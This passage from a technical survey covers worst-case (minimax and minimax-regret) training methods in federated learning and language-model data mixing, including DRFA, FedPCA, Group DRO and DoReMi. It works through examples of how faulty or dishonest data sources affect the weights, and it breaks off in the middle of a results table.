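The original algorithm updates λ at every step, so the server has to communicate with the sources each time, which is impractical for phones. In 2020 Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi showed in *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging* how to update λ only once per round, with several local steps between updates. Their method, DRFA, works as follows.

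The server draws a group of clients at random, with probabilities given by λ, and sends them the current model and the number of a randomly chosen local step. Each client trains for the full number of steps and returns two models, the final one and the one it had at the chosen step. The server averages the final models to get the next shared model. It averages the others into a snapshot, which it sends to a second group of clients, drawn uniformly. These clients report their losses on the snapshot, which the server uses to update λ. Because the chosen step is random, the snapshot's losses multiplied by the number of local steps equal, on average, the sum of the losses the server would have collected after every step.

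For convex losses, this cuts the number of communication rounds from order T to order T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, 10,000 training steps need 1,000 rounds. In exchange, the error shrinks more slowly, as 1/T^(3/8) instead of the original algorithm's 1/√T. Deng and colleagues tested DRFA on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten categories, with ten devices that each held one category. DRFA reached 50% accuracy on the worst device in fewer rounds than either the original algorithm or q-FedAvg, which uses the power rule. Plain federated averaging had not reached 50% after 300 rounds. DRFA's average accuracy was as good as federated averaging's.

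In DRFA, sources with more weight take part in training more often, and the weights depend on losses that the clients report themselves. At the settings in this experiment, each round adds at least 0.08 times the reported loss to a reporting device's weight before the projection. If honest losses are around 2, a single false report of 30 puts a device more than 1 ahead of all the others. The projection then gives that device all the weight, so the server would draw only that device for the next round.

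Deng and colleagues mention that a malicious node may send a very large fake gradient for λ, and they suggest a penalty on λ as protection. Their variant DRFA-Prox handles such penalties and keeps the same convergence rate. But the penalties they list, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far λ is from some reference weights), cannot exceed a fixed maximum when the reference gives every source some weight, so a large enough fake gradient outweighs them. A fixed cap on each weight, as in CVaR, would limit the malicious node's weight however large its fake gradient was. The Fashion-MNIST experiments include no malicious node, so they don't show how much the penalty helps.

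### Groups of phones

Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021) followed the advice to cluster in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*. A phone typically holds only a few hundred examples, so the generalisation bound is very loose if every phone is a source. They instead defined a few groups, either by kind of data (messages, emails, documents) or by kind of client, such as its country. When the groups are kinds of data, one phone can belong to several. Each client's distribution is a mixture of the groups' distributions, so a model's highest loss over mixtures of groups is at least as high as its highest loss over mixtures of clients.

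In each round, a participating phone computes its total loss and number of examples in each group, then trains on its data with the current group weights. It sends the losses, counts and model update through secure aggregation, so the server sees only totals across phones. The server then multiplies each group's weight by exp(γ × the group's average loss), where γ is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. Group DRO, discussed below with language models, sets its weights in the same way. The method adds only a few numbers per group to each message.

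Ro and colleagues tried agnostic federated learning on posts from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and then on real phones, where they trained a Spanish keyboard model with about 1.5 million clients. On Stack Overflow, perplexity fell from 53.1 to 51.9 on answers, the harder group, but rose from 43.4 to 52.7 on questions. For the keyboard model, perplexity fell from 56.0 to 53.4 for Argentina, but rose from 44.2 to 52.2 for the United States and from 50.5 to 60.6 for a group of other Latin American countries.

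These gains are small compared with the harm to the other groups. The keyboard result is also odd because the method is meant to minimise the highest loss, yet the highest perplexity of the three groups rose from 56.0 to 60.6. This could not happen on the training data if the model minimised the highest loss exactly. Ro and colleagues stress that their model did less harm to the other two groups than one trained only on Argentine phones, but they don't discuss the rise in the maximum. One possible explanation is that the multiplicative weights depend on every earlier loss, so Argentina's weight may have stayed high because of the early rounds, even after this was no longer necessary. The balance between gains and harm was much better in a smaller test on handwriting, where accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.7% for high-school students and fell from 86.3% to 84.9% for census workers.

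Grouping also dilutes a faulty phone's loss by averaging it with the losses of many other phones. If the faulty phone still raises the average, the whole group gains weight, including the phones that work properly. Averaging doesn't dilute faults that a group shares, such as a bad software update for one region. And since secure aggregation hides individual losses, the server can't use them to find the faulty phone.

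### Correcting client drift

When clients take several local steps between messages, each model drifts towards its own client's data, and the average of the drifted models may perform poorly. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization* (Krouka, Ben Issaid and Bennis, 2025) adds a correction for this drift to DRFA. The resulting method, DRDM, keeps DRFA's sampling and snapshots but adds two terms to the objective each client minimises. One penalises distance from the shared model. The other cancels the gradient that remained at the end of the client's previous round, so that local training does not pull the client's model away from a shared model that already suits the combined objective. The idea comes from FedDyn, an averaging method.

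In a test with 30 clients on Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of cursive Japanese characters, accuracy on the worst client was 91.6% for DRDM, 74.8% for DRFA and 68.4% for federated averaging. SCAFFOLD, which corrects drift but minimises the average loss, reached 75.2%. When the clients also had unequal amounts of data, worst-client accuracy was 64.5% for DRFA, 64.1% for federated averaging and 67.6% for SCAFFOLD. So in this setting, correcting drift helped the worst-served client at least as much as changing the objective did. Krouka and colleagues don't include FedDyn in this comparison, so it's unclear how much of DRDM's large lead comes from the minimax objective. This matters for faulty sources because an averaging method with good drift correction gives a source no extra weight for having a high loss.

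In *FEDERAGE*, Rahimi and Kalogerias (September 2026) drop the explicit weights. They point out that Mohri and colleagues' approach presumes a server that can call on every client and weight it. In practice, some clients rarely appear, and the server doesn't know how often each one is available. They use "agnostic" in a second sense, to refer to this ignorance of availability.

In this method, each client keeps a threshold, an estimate of the loss that only the worst α share of small batches of data exceed. During local training, the client multiplies the gradient of any batch above the threshold by 1 − γ + γ/α, and that of any other batch by 1 − γ, where γ sets how much the worst cases matter. The server takes plain averages of the models and thresholds it receives. The combined objective mixes the average loss and CVaR. A batch from a client that rarely takes part tends to have a high loss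 and so gets a larger multiplier, without an estimate of how rarely the client takes part.

Rahimi and Kalogerias tested this with 30 clients, three of which took part in each round. When availability was very uneven, the method reached 84.0% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, while SCAFFOLD reached 77.4% and federated averaging 61.8%. When availability was even, the method and SCAFFOLD were about level, at 84.0% and 84.2%. They did not compare the method with DRFA or the original agnostic algorithm.

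FedeRage limits the influence of a client that follows the protocol but has bad data, which the minimax methods do not. Even if all the client's batches lie above the threshold, the multiplier is fixed at a value between 1.9 and 50.5, depending on the settings, within the range that Rahimi and Kalogerias recommend. The server also gives the client's model no more weight than any other when it averages them. FedeRage doesn't limit a Byzantine client's influence in this way, because each client applies its own multiplier and can send back any model.

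### No faulty clients in the tests

All the clients in these experiments, from the 2019 census data to the 2026 image tests, are honest, though they differ in their data, number of examples or availability. The results show that an honest but unusual source usually benefits. They don't cover faulty sources, whose effect has to be worked out from theory and arithmetic.

Adding a faulty client to the same tests would not be enough, because most of them measure a method's accuracy on the worst client using that client's own labels. A client with random labels would almost certainly be the worst, and its accuracy would be about the same under every method. If the labels were wrong in some consistent way, a method could improve its score by learning the errors. A useful test would have to score only the honest clients and report the worst accuracy among them.

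## Minimax regret: correcting for sources that are noisier than others

In the coin-flip example, minimax training gave all the weight to a source that no model could predict. One remedy is to compare the sources by their regret, the part of each loss above the noise floor f_i*. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, do this by minimising the largest regret instead of the largest loss:

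min over w of max over i of [f_i(w) − f_i*].

The criterion is much older than machine learning, and Leonard Savage wrote about it in 1951.

### A constant and a coin

Agarwal and Zhang show the difference with two sources. One always produces 0.1, and the other is a fair coin that produces 0 or 1. The model is a single estimate of the mean, the loss is squared error, and the only candidates are 0.3 and 0.6.

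| Estimate | Loss on constant | Loss on coin | Largest loss | Regret on constant | Regret on coin | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Both losses on the coin include its variance of 0.25, so the coin has the higher loss with either estimate. Minimising the largest loss therefore selects 0.6, which, compared with 0.3, lowers the coin's loss by 0.03 and raises the constant's by 0.21. Minimising the largest regret selects 0.3, which is 0.2 away from each of the true means, 0.1 and 0.5. If any estimate were allowed, minimax loss would give 0.5, the coin's mean, and minimax regret would still give 0.3.

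The guarantees differ in the same way. Suppose several sources have the same mean but different variances. Agarwal and Zhang's bound for minimax regret limits the loss on each source to that source's own variance, plus sampling error. The corresponding bound for minimax loss on every source is the largest variance among them.

### When the largest loss is the better guide

Minimax regret doesn't always lead to the better model. Agarwal and Zhang also give an example with three candidate models and two sources, A and B, in which one loss contains a small constant, set here to 0.01.

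| Model | Loss on A | Loss on B | Largest loss | Regret on A | Regret on B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

Minimax loss selects model 3, which Agarwal and Zhang say is arguably the right choice. Minimax regret selects model 2, which beats model 3 by 0.01 on A but loses to it by 0.5 on B. This happens because model 1's perfect score sets the standard for A. Neither objective selects model 1, but removing it from the list would change the minimax-regret choice to model 3.

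Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this can happen when the best models for different sources differ greatly, perhaps because of overfitting. A source with swapped labels can have the same effect, because its floor may be close to zero, and every reasonable model then has a large regret on it.

### The coin flip and the ten sensors again

In Mohri and colleagues' example, one source always has label 1 and the other is a fair coin flip. The certain source has a floor of zero and the coin flip has a floor of log 2. Setting the two regrets equal gives

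−log q = −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q) − log 2,

so q/(1 − q) = 4 and q = 4/5.

| Training | q | Regret on certain source | Regret on coin flip | Coin flip's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 3/4 | 0.288 | 0.144 | 1/2 |
| Minimax loss | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimax regret | 4/5 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 2/5 |

Minimax regret gives the coin flip even less weight than pooling does, partly because there are only two sources. With 99 certain sources and one coin flip, pooled training predicts 0.995, while minimax regret still predicts 0.8 and gives the coin flip 2/5 of the weight. The loss on each certain source is 0.005 under pooling and 0.223 under minimax regret. If the coin flip is really a device with broken labelling software, minimax regret does less damage than minimax loss but is still much worse than an average. Random labels raise the source's lowest achievable loss, which regret subtracts,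 but they also move its best prediction from 1 to 1/2, which regret treats as a genuine difference between sources.

In the sensor network, nine sensors read 0 and the tenth varies as follows.

| Tenth sensor | Average | Minimax loss | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 10 | w = 1 | w = 5 | w = 5 |
| Reads 10 on average, with variance 100 | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 5 |
| Reports a loss of 100 for every model | w = 0 | any w from −10 to 10 | w = 0 |

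Subtracting the floor turns the tenth sensor's loss, (w − 10)² + c, back into (w − 10)², so the noise no longer matters. It also removes the crashed device's influence, because that device's regret is zero for every model. But a sensor that reads ten degrees too high has a floor of zero, or of its noise variance if it is noisy, because w = 10 fits its readings as well as possible. Its regret is as large as that of an accurate sensor in a boiler room, and it keeps half the weight.

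For squared error, minimax regret generally corrects for differences in noise between sources. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* shows that minimising the largest regret amounts to minimising the largest squared distance between the model's predictions and the sources' true average outcomes, after allowing for what the best model in the class can achieve. Scatter around a source's average therefore doesn't affect the objective, but errors that shift the average still do.

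Regret corrects for faults that add the same amount to a source's loss under every model, such as a crashed device or readings that scatter evenly around their usual value. It doesn't correct for miscalibration or swapped labels, which change which model fits the source best. Random labels have both effects, so regret only partly corrects for them.

*Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (Zhang, Huang and Imai, 2026) applies regret to experiments at several sites to predict how a treatment's effect varies between people. When the sites differ in a single coefficient, the minimax-regret answer is the midrange, halfway between the largest and smallest values, so one badly run experiment can move it arbitrarily far. The method treats all differences between sites as real, including differences in how the experimenters delivered the treatment.

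Zhang and colleagues allow a cap on how much any site can contribute to the target population. In the sensor network, the regret on a mixture that gives the tenth sensor weight λ is (w − 10λ)². If λ can't exceed a cap c, the extreme cases are λ = 0 and λ = c, and w = 5c minimizes the worst-case regret. A cap of 0.2 gives w = 1, the same as the average. The cap would reduce the tenth sensor's influence by just as much if it were correctly measuring a hot boiler room.

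### What it takes to know the floor

Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm first fits a separate model to each source to find that source's lowest loss. It then alternates between fitting a shared model to the weighted data and multiplying each source's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the source's regret. The computation grows in proportion to the number of sources, and Agarwal and Zhang leave large collections as an open problem.

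*Taking a Moment* measured this extra training time on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with four groups defined by sex and hair colour. Minimax-loss training took 4 hours 49 minutes. Minimax regret took 5 hours 2 minutes, plus 7 hours 28 minutes to fit the four separate models.

Its own method avoids the separate fits. A second model f searches each group for a pattern in the errors of the main model h, and the main model tries to minimise the largest value of

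max over f of the average of 2(y − h(x))f(x) − f(x)².

Pure noise has no pattern for f to fit, so with unlimited data it adds nothing to this score. If f can represent the difference between h and the group's best model, the score equals the regret for squared error. On CelebA, this approach took 7 hours 28 minutes in total. DoReMi, a method for weighting language-model training text, takes another shortcut by comparing each loss with that of a single reference model. Chen and colleagues' method for imitating several expert models instead uses each domain's own best level so far.

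In a federated network, each device would have to fit its own model to estimate its noise floor, and many devices have too little data to do this well. If a device measures the floor on the same examples it used for fitting, the estimate tends to be too low, because the model has partly fitted the noise. In ordinary linear regression with k coefficients and m examples, the estimate is too low by k/m of the noise variance on average. With 100 coefficients and 200 examples, half the noise variance would remain in the regret. A large neural network can memorise even random labels, which would bring the estimated floor close to zero and make the regret almost equal to the raw loss.

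Measuring the floor on new examples creates the opposite problem. A model trained on very little data does badly on new examples, so the estimated floor is too high and the source's estimated regret is too small. A source that is unusual but not faulty, and has few examples, could then lose the extra weight that the objective was meant to give it.

Agarwal and Zhang also propose a scaled version that divides each source's regret by a number reflecting how hard it is to estimate. For the income data in the previous section, this number would be about nine for the 413 people with doctorates and about one for everyone else. The scaling makes the other sources' guarantees less dependent on the smallest source, but the regret of people with doctorates would have to be about nine times as large as everyone else's before they counted as the worst-served group. The scaling does not distinguish a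 faulty phone from a working one with the same amount of data.

A dishonest source can misreport its floor. If the noisy tenth sensor understates its floor by d, the answer becomes w = 5 + d/20, up to w = 10. If its variance is 100, reporting a floor of zero gives the same answer as minimax loss. The server can't check the report without seeing the data. The same thing happens without dishonesty if a sensor becomes noisy only after measuring its floor.

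### Tests with unequal noise

*Taking a Moment* describes a synthetic test with 50 groups of 100 examples each. Half the groups followed the curve y = x² with a noise variance between 1 and 2. The other half followed y = x² + 1 with a variance of at most 0.1. Minimax loss produced a curve near the lower, noisier parabola, while minimax regret and the moment method produced one about halfway between the two. The halfway curve is the correct result if the two halves really do follow different parabolas. If the noisy groups' sensors read one unit too low, it would still be about half a unit off for every group.

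The researchers compared the methods on the original CelebA data and on a version with noisy labels. They measured how far each group's accuracy fell short of the best attainable for that group, and took the largest shortfall.

| Method | Largest shortfall, original labels (points) | Largest shortfall, noisy labels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax loss | 10.0 | 28.9 |
| Minimax regret | 10.0 | 10.0 |
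| Moment method | 13.3 | 10.0 |

With noisy labels, minimax loss did worst on blond men. Minimax regret reduced their shortfall by almost 19 points and raised average accuracy slightly, from 73.2% to 73.9%. On the original labels, the two objectives gave almost the same results, so the extra seven and a half hours of fitting made little difference. The moment method was less accurate on average than the other two, by about three points on the original labels and two to three points on the noisy ones.

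*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on principal component analysis, which summarises many variables by a few directions that capture most of their variation. The loss is the reconstruction error, the variation that the summary misses. Independent noise of variance σ² in each of a source's p variables adds (p − k)σ² to the error of a summary with k directions, whichever directions it uses, so this amount cancels in the regret.

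Fries and colleagues simulated five sources, each with 20 variables, 2,000 examples and a different, randomly chosen noise level. They then scored the summaries on new data without the added noise, which shows whether the noise had distorted what the method learned. Over 25 repetitions, minimax regret performed about as well as it did without noise, while minimax reconstruction error did worse. This was true even when the summary had too few directions to capture all the real variation.

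Minimising regret can leave the worst-served source worse off when there is no noise to correct. In a small example by Fries and colleagues with two noiseless sources and one direction, maximising the worst explained variance captures 36% of the variation in both sources. Minimising regret captures 54% in one and only 24% in the other, because the second source has less variation that a single direction could capture.

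### Real data without added noise

Fries and colleagues also applied the method to measurements of carbon, water and energy exchange between ecosystems and the atmosphere. They learned two directions from five regions of the world and tested them on eight others, repeating this for 20 random splits. A version of regret that also adjusts for each region's total variance did better than pooling on the worst test region in 16 of the 20 splits. It had the largest median gain of the methods they compared, including one that directly maximised the worst region's explained share.

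Results on Californian house prices were less favourable. In *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026) adapted random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They grew the trees in the usual way, then adjusted the predictions at the ends of the branches to minimise either the largest loss or the largest regret over the training counties. A county's regret is its loss minus the error of a tree fitted to that county alone. They divided the 25 largest counties into five sets, trained on four sets at a time and recorded the largest squared error among the five counties left out.

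| Counties left out | Ordinary forest | Minimax loss | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.452 |
| Set II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.403 |
| Set III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.946 |
| Set IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 0.839 |
| Set V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.546 |

Minimax regret did best on Set II but worse than an ordinary forest on the other four. The score is raw error, which favours minimax loss, and there may also have been little noise to correct. Freni and colleagues found that forests trained and tested within the same county had fairly similar errors across counties, which suggests similar noise floors. Marin, San Francisco and San Mateo were hard to predict mainly for forests trained elsewhere. If the floors are similar, a high loss is already a reasonable sign that the model serves a county badly, and subtracting an estimated floor may just add error.

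Zhang and colleagues' simulations don't test the noise correction either, because all ten sites had the same noise level and minimax regret wasn't compared with minimax loss. In 1,000 repetitions with 5,000 people across the ten sites, minimax regret had a lower worst-site error than pooling, including when one site was ten times as large as the others. Comparing it with minimax loss is hard here because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, so the noise in individual effects is generally unknown. Regret requires only an estimate of the average effect at each site for people with given characteristics.

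### Telling mislabelled clients from badly served ones

*FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the faults that minimax regret does not correct. (PCA here stands for performance-capacity analysis, not principal component analysis.) In its experiments on brain scans, a federated method that favours high-loss clients performed worse than plain averaging once some clients had wrong labels. Adding a defence against wrong labels reduced the weight of those clients, but also that of honest clients with rare kinds of data. Both kinds of client had high losses, so a rule based on loss treated them alike.

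FedPCA adds a second measurement that doesn't use the labels. Each client passes its images through the shared model and records the features, the numbers that the model computes in its middle layers. It sorts these into C clusters, one per class, and calculates a dispersion score:

S = log[Σ_j n_j ‖μ − μ_j‖² / (C − 1)],

where n_j is the number of examples in cluster j, μ_j is the cluster's centre and μ is the centre of all the client's features. Well-separated clusters give a high score and suggest that the model can handle these images. A client with common data and correct labels should therefore have high dispersion and low loss, and one with rare data should have low dispersion and high loss. High dispersion together with high loss suggests that the labels are wrong.

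In each round, the server uses a Gaussian mixture model to sort the clients into three groups by these two numbers. It treats the group whose loss is unexpectedly high for its dispersion as mislabelled. Clients in that group either skip training or train only on images the model classifies with high confidence, using its predictions as labels. When the server averages the updates, it gives more weight to clients with low dispersion and a large share of reliable labels.

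FedPCA and regret have opposite effects on the weight of a client that has swapped two labels throughout. Regret measures how far the client's loss exceeds that of a model trained on the swapped labels. This gap is large, so the client's weight rises. FedPCA compares the client's loss with what the images alone would suggest, and lowers the client's weight because the loss is much higher.

The method has weaknesses. Clients compute both numbers themselves, so a dishonest client can report values typical of rare data. The dispersion score is a sum over examples, not an average, so a client with ten times as many images scores about 2.3 higher for the same separation, and a small mislabelled client may look like one with rare data. The server also always labels one of the three groups as mislabelled, so it may penalise honest clients when no client has wrong labels.

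FedPCA also assumes that honest but unusual clients have unusual inputs. That is plausible for scans of a rare condition, but it fails when similar inputs have different correct answers in different places. The boiler room is an example, since none of the model's inputs distinguish it from the other rooms. A label-free score would be the same for the boiler room and a broken sensor, so FedPCA would be no better than the loss at distinguishing them.

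## DoReMi: worst-case weighting of text sources in language-model training

A developer who trains a language model usually has all the text in one place, so no source has to report its own loss. The developer still has to choose how much of each collection to use. The Pile, a public data set of about 800 gigabytes, has 22 collections, including web pages, Wikipedia, computer code, court opinions and emails from the energy company Enron. Some collections are much easier to predict than others, and any large web crawl contains text that nobody would want a model to imitate.

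### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced the standard algorithm for worst-case training over known groups. Group DRO has the same objective as agnostic federated learning, but it updates the mixture weights by multiplying instead of adding. After each batch,

new λ_i ∝ λ_i exp(η f_i(w)),

where η is a step size. The model then takes a gradient step under the new weights.

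Suppose again that two sources have equal weights and losses of 1 and 3, and that η = 0.1. Multiplying the weights of 0.5 by e^0.1 and e^0.3 gives 0.553 and 0.675, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.45 and 0.55. If the losses stay the same for 20 steps, the second source ends up with 98% of the weight.

A large neural network can fit all its training data, which brings every group's loss close to zero, so the group weights have little effect. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' tests, a network predicted hair colour in CelebA photographs. Without extra regularisation, Group DRO and average training both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in new data. A strong penalty on large parameters, which stops the network from fitting all the training data, raised Group DRO to 86.7% and lowered average training to 37.8%.

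The same penalty would stop the network from memorising a group's random labels, which otherwise makes the group's loss disappear. The loss would instead stay high, and the group would gain weight.

### Why raw loss fails for text

A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the next token (a word or word fragment). The noise floor is the text's entropy, which varies between topics.

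Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, ran into this problem with a mixture of restaurant reviews and newswire. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, but one trained on a mixture that was 90% newswire had 43. They tried to reduce this gap by sorting the sentences into ten topics and applying CVaR over the topics. With raw losses, the model concentrated almost entirely on newswire, which has the higher entropy.

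They solved this by subtracting a baseline from each topic's loss. The baseline came from a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. Such a model greatly overestimates the entropy, but this does no harm as long as the overestimate is about the same for every topic. With the baseline, perplexity on reviews was 5.5 points lower than with ordinary training on the mixture.

Oren and colleagues also tried CVaR over single sentences, without grouping them by topic. Perplexity on reviews rose above 80, because the worst group could then consist entirely of garbled sentences. DORO, a later method, discards the highest-loss examples before selecting the worst group. Grouping by topic averages scattered junk with good text, but it does not protect against a topic that is all junk.

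### How DoReMi works

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used Group DRO to choose the proportions of the training text. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a small reference model on the default proportions.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with Group DRO, using excess loss instead of loss. A token's excess is the proxy's loss minus the finished reference model's loss, or zero if that is negative. A source's excess is the average over its tokens in the batch.
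3. Average the mixture weights over all the training steps, and discard the proxy.
4. Train the full-size model on text sampled in these proportions.

The step size η is 1, so weights can change quickly. If one source's excess is 0.1 higher than another's for 50 steps, its weight relative to the other grows about 150-fold. After each update, the algorithm mixes the new weights with equal weights, in proportions of 99.9% and 0.1%, so that no source's weight falls to zero.

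DoReMi measures each source's excess loss against one reference model trained on the pooled data instead of against that source's own best model, so the reference loss is only a stand-in for the noise floor. In the network of ten sensors, the pooled reference is w = 1, with a loss of 1 on each ordinary sensor and 81 on the tenth. The excesses are therefore w² − 1 and (w − 10)² − 81. Both are zero at w = 1, and any other w makes one of them positive. Minimizing the larger excess therefore gives the plain average, w = 1, whereas minimax regret gave w = 5. The tenth sensor has no more influence than it has in the plain average, whether it is broken or working properly in a boiler room.

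The same argument applies whenever the reference is the best possible model for its own mixture. No other model can then do better on every source, so the reference itself minimises the highest excess loss, and the weights that produce it are the default proportions. DoReMi produces different weights because it compares a proxy that is still training with a finished reference model. It gives more weight to sources where the proxy's loss is further above the reference's, and averages the weights over training. The result therefore depends on the course of training as well as on the data.

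### The 2023 results

Xie and colleagues used reference and proxy models with 280 million parameters to set the proportions for a model with 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation used to train the large one. On the Pile, the large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 26.6%, compared with 20.0% for the baseline, and it matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Its perplexity was lower than the baseline's on all 22 collections, including those whose share DoReMi had cut. Xie and colleagues suggest that the easiest and hardest collections need few examples, and that extra training on the rest also improves the model's predictions on them.

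DoReMi also tests the procedure with raw loss in place of excess loss. The resulting proportions made a 280-million-parameter model worse on every collection. Even the highest loss on any collection, which the objective is supposed to reduce, rose from 2.39 to 2.66. With excess loss, it fell to 2.19.

A larger proxy gave quite different weights, as these examples show.

| Collection | Default | 280-million proxy | 1-billion proxy |
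|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 0.112 | 0.606 | 0.120 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.329 |
| Wikipedia | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.096 |
| PubMed abstracts | 0.085 | 0.011 | 0.146 |
| ArXiv papers | 0.105 | 0.004 | 0.038 |

With the larger proxy's weights, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 22.4%, better than the default but well below 26.6%. The 1-billion-parameter proxy was worse than an ordinary model of its size on all 22 collections, so Group DRO may have trained it badly.

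### Later comparisons

The weights also depend on how long the proxy model trains. *Chameleon* (2025) reports that DoReMi gave scientific papers from arXiv a weight of 0.251 after 1,000 steps and 0.057 after 10,000.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (*Aioli*, 2024) compared several mixing methods on six combinations of sources, using 160-million-parameter models. DoReMi beat equal weights on three. It was 5.3 perplexity points worse than equal weights on GitHub code with web text, and 6.9 points worse when Wikipedia was added to a similar pair. A shorter search reduced these gaps to 1.8 and 1.2 points, but widened the gap on the full set of seven sources from 0.7 to 2.3. One weakness they identify is that DoReMi's update accounts for how training on a source affects performance on that source, but not on the others.

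Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report better results in *DataFlex*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6 billion and then 30 billion tokens, and both times DoReMi improved perplexity and accuracy on a test of general knowledge compared with the data set's default proportions. They did not compare DoReMi with equal weights.

Yuan, Lei and colleagues found in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (July 2026) that DoReMi's weights swung back and forth throughout training. They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 17 of the Pile's collections and averaged accuracy over 13 tasks.

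| Proportions from | Accuracy (%) | Computation for the search |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | 45.75 | – |
| Pile-CC only | 47.83 | – |
| DoReMi | 47.94 | 2.1 × 10^18 |
| RegMix | 48.22 | 3.1 × 10^18 |
| ByDoRe (their method) | 48.50 | 2.4 × 10^16 |

DoReMi beat the human-chosen proportions by about two points, but so did using web pages alone. Most of DoReMi's advantage in this test may therefore come from choosing more web text, which doesn't require a minimax objective. In a second test aimed at code and emails, DoReMi beat RegMix by five points and was slightly behind ByDoRe.

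RegMix fits a formula to the results of many small training runs and picks the mixture with the best predicted result. *Olmix* (2026) also uses small runs, in batches of 64 or 128. ByDoRe still adjusts weights during a single run, but it does so to improve performance on a chosen validation set and, like the other two methods, does not train for the worst source.

### Random text and learnable junk

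Suppose one of the collections consists of uniformly random tokens. Xie and colleagues' models had a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even the best possible model has a loss of about 12.5 per token on this text. Their 280-million-parameter baseline averaged 2.3 on the real collections. With these raw losses and a step size of 1, one update would increase the random collection's relative weight more than 20,000-fold.

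Excess loss subtracts the reference model's loss, which is just as high on the random text, so the two losses cancel. Xie and colleagues simulated this with three sources and a vocabulary of three tokens. One source always produced the same token, one produced the tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and one was uniformly random. DoReMi gave them weights of 0.39, 0.61 and 0.00, and the resulting model did better on all three than a model trained with equal weights. The example suits the method, because the proxy starts out predicting uniformly and has nothing to learn about the random source. If the random tokens had unequal frequencies, the source would gain some weight while the proxy learned those frequencies.

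Setting negative excesses to zero also weakens the cancellation. If the proxy's loss is 0.2 above the reference's on half the tokens and 0.2 below on the other half, the average excess is zero, but DoReMi computes 0.1. A source on which the two models' losses differ erratically can therefore appear to have room for improvement.

Suppose the bad collection is learnable, such as thousands of machine-written product pages with invented specifications. The reference model has trained on these pages and predicts them fairly well. The proxy hasn't learned them yet, so its excess loss on them is high and the collection gains weight. If the pages follow a simple template, the proxy soon predicts them about as well as the reference model does, and the weight falls again. If they are varied enough to take a long time to learn, the excess loss and the weight both stay high.

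Excess loss measures how much the proxy still has to learn from a source, not whether the text is true or useful. The middle source in the simulation would have received its weight of 0.61 even if it had been spam. A validation set of trusted text, as in ByDoRe, would help, since the spam would gain weight only if training on it improved predictions of the trusted text. But someone then has to decide which text to trust, and a legitimate but unusual collection missing from the validation set could lose its weight too.

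### Worst-case scheduling with several teachers

The method for imitating expert models, mentioned earlier with the ten sensors, also chooses proportions, but while the final model is training. The 3-billion-parameter student answers prompts, and the expert teacher for each domain scores the answer token by token. In their November 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues identify three ways ordinary Group DRO goes wrong when it has only noisy estimates of the losses.

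They call the first *worst-case misjudgment*. In their test run, the domain with the highest estimated loss changed 52 times in 145 steps. With spikes excluded, the gap between the highest and second-highest loss was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise in 54% of steps. The errors don't cancel, because the noise multiplies the loss. If the logarithm of the noise is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the loss estimates are 65% too high on average, so a source gains weight just by being noisier.

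The second, *spike hijacking*, is the lasting effect of one extreme reading, as in the code spike described earlier. At Chen and colleagues' step size of 0.03, a single reading of 30 times the starting level multiplies a domain's relative weight by about 2.5. The third, *misplaced protection*, is favouring a domain whose losses are naturally large.

Their method, RDS-MOPD, has a remedy for each.

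- **Noise:** The scheduler scores each domain by its remaining loss times its recent rate of improvement, and gives higher scores a larger share of the prompts. When the leading score is less than four times its standard error, the shares move towards equality.
- **Spikes:** It limits each new loss to within a factor of about 1.65 of the median of the previous five. A lasting change passes through in full after three steps. It also calculates the shares afresh at each update instead of multiplying the old ones.
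- **Difficulty:** It multiplies each domain's share by the ratio of its current loss to its own lowest level so far, up to a maximum of 2, and then rescales. A minimum share keeps this step from starving the other domains.

Chen and colleagues tested the student on two benchmarks per domain. The table gives the average scores, in per cent. Each of the last three rows comes from a single run with one remedy removed, and the other rows are averages of three runs.

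| Method | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 23.3 | 21.4 | 46.7 | 30.5 |
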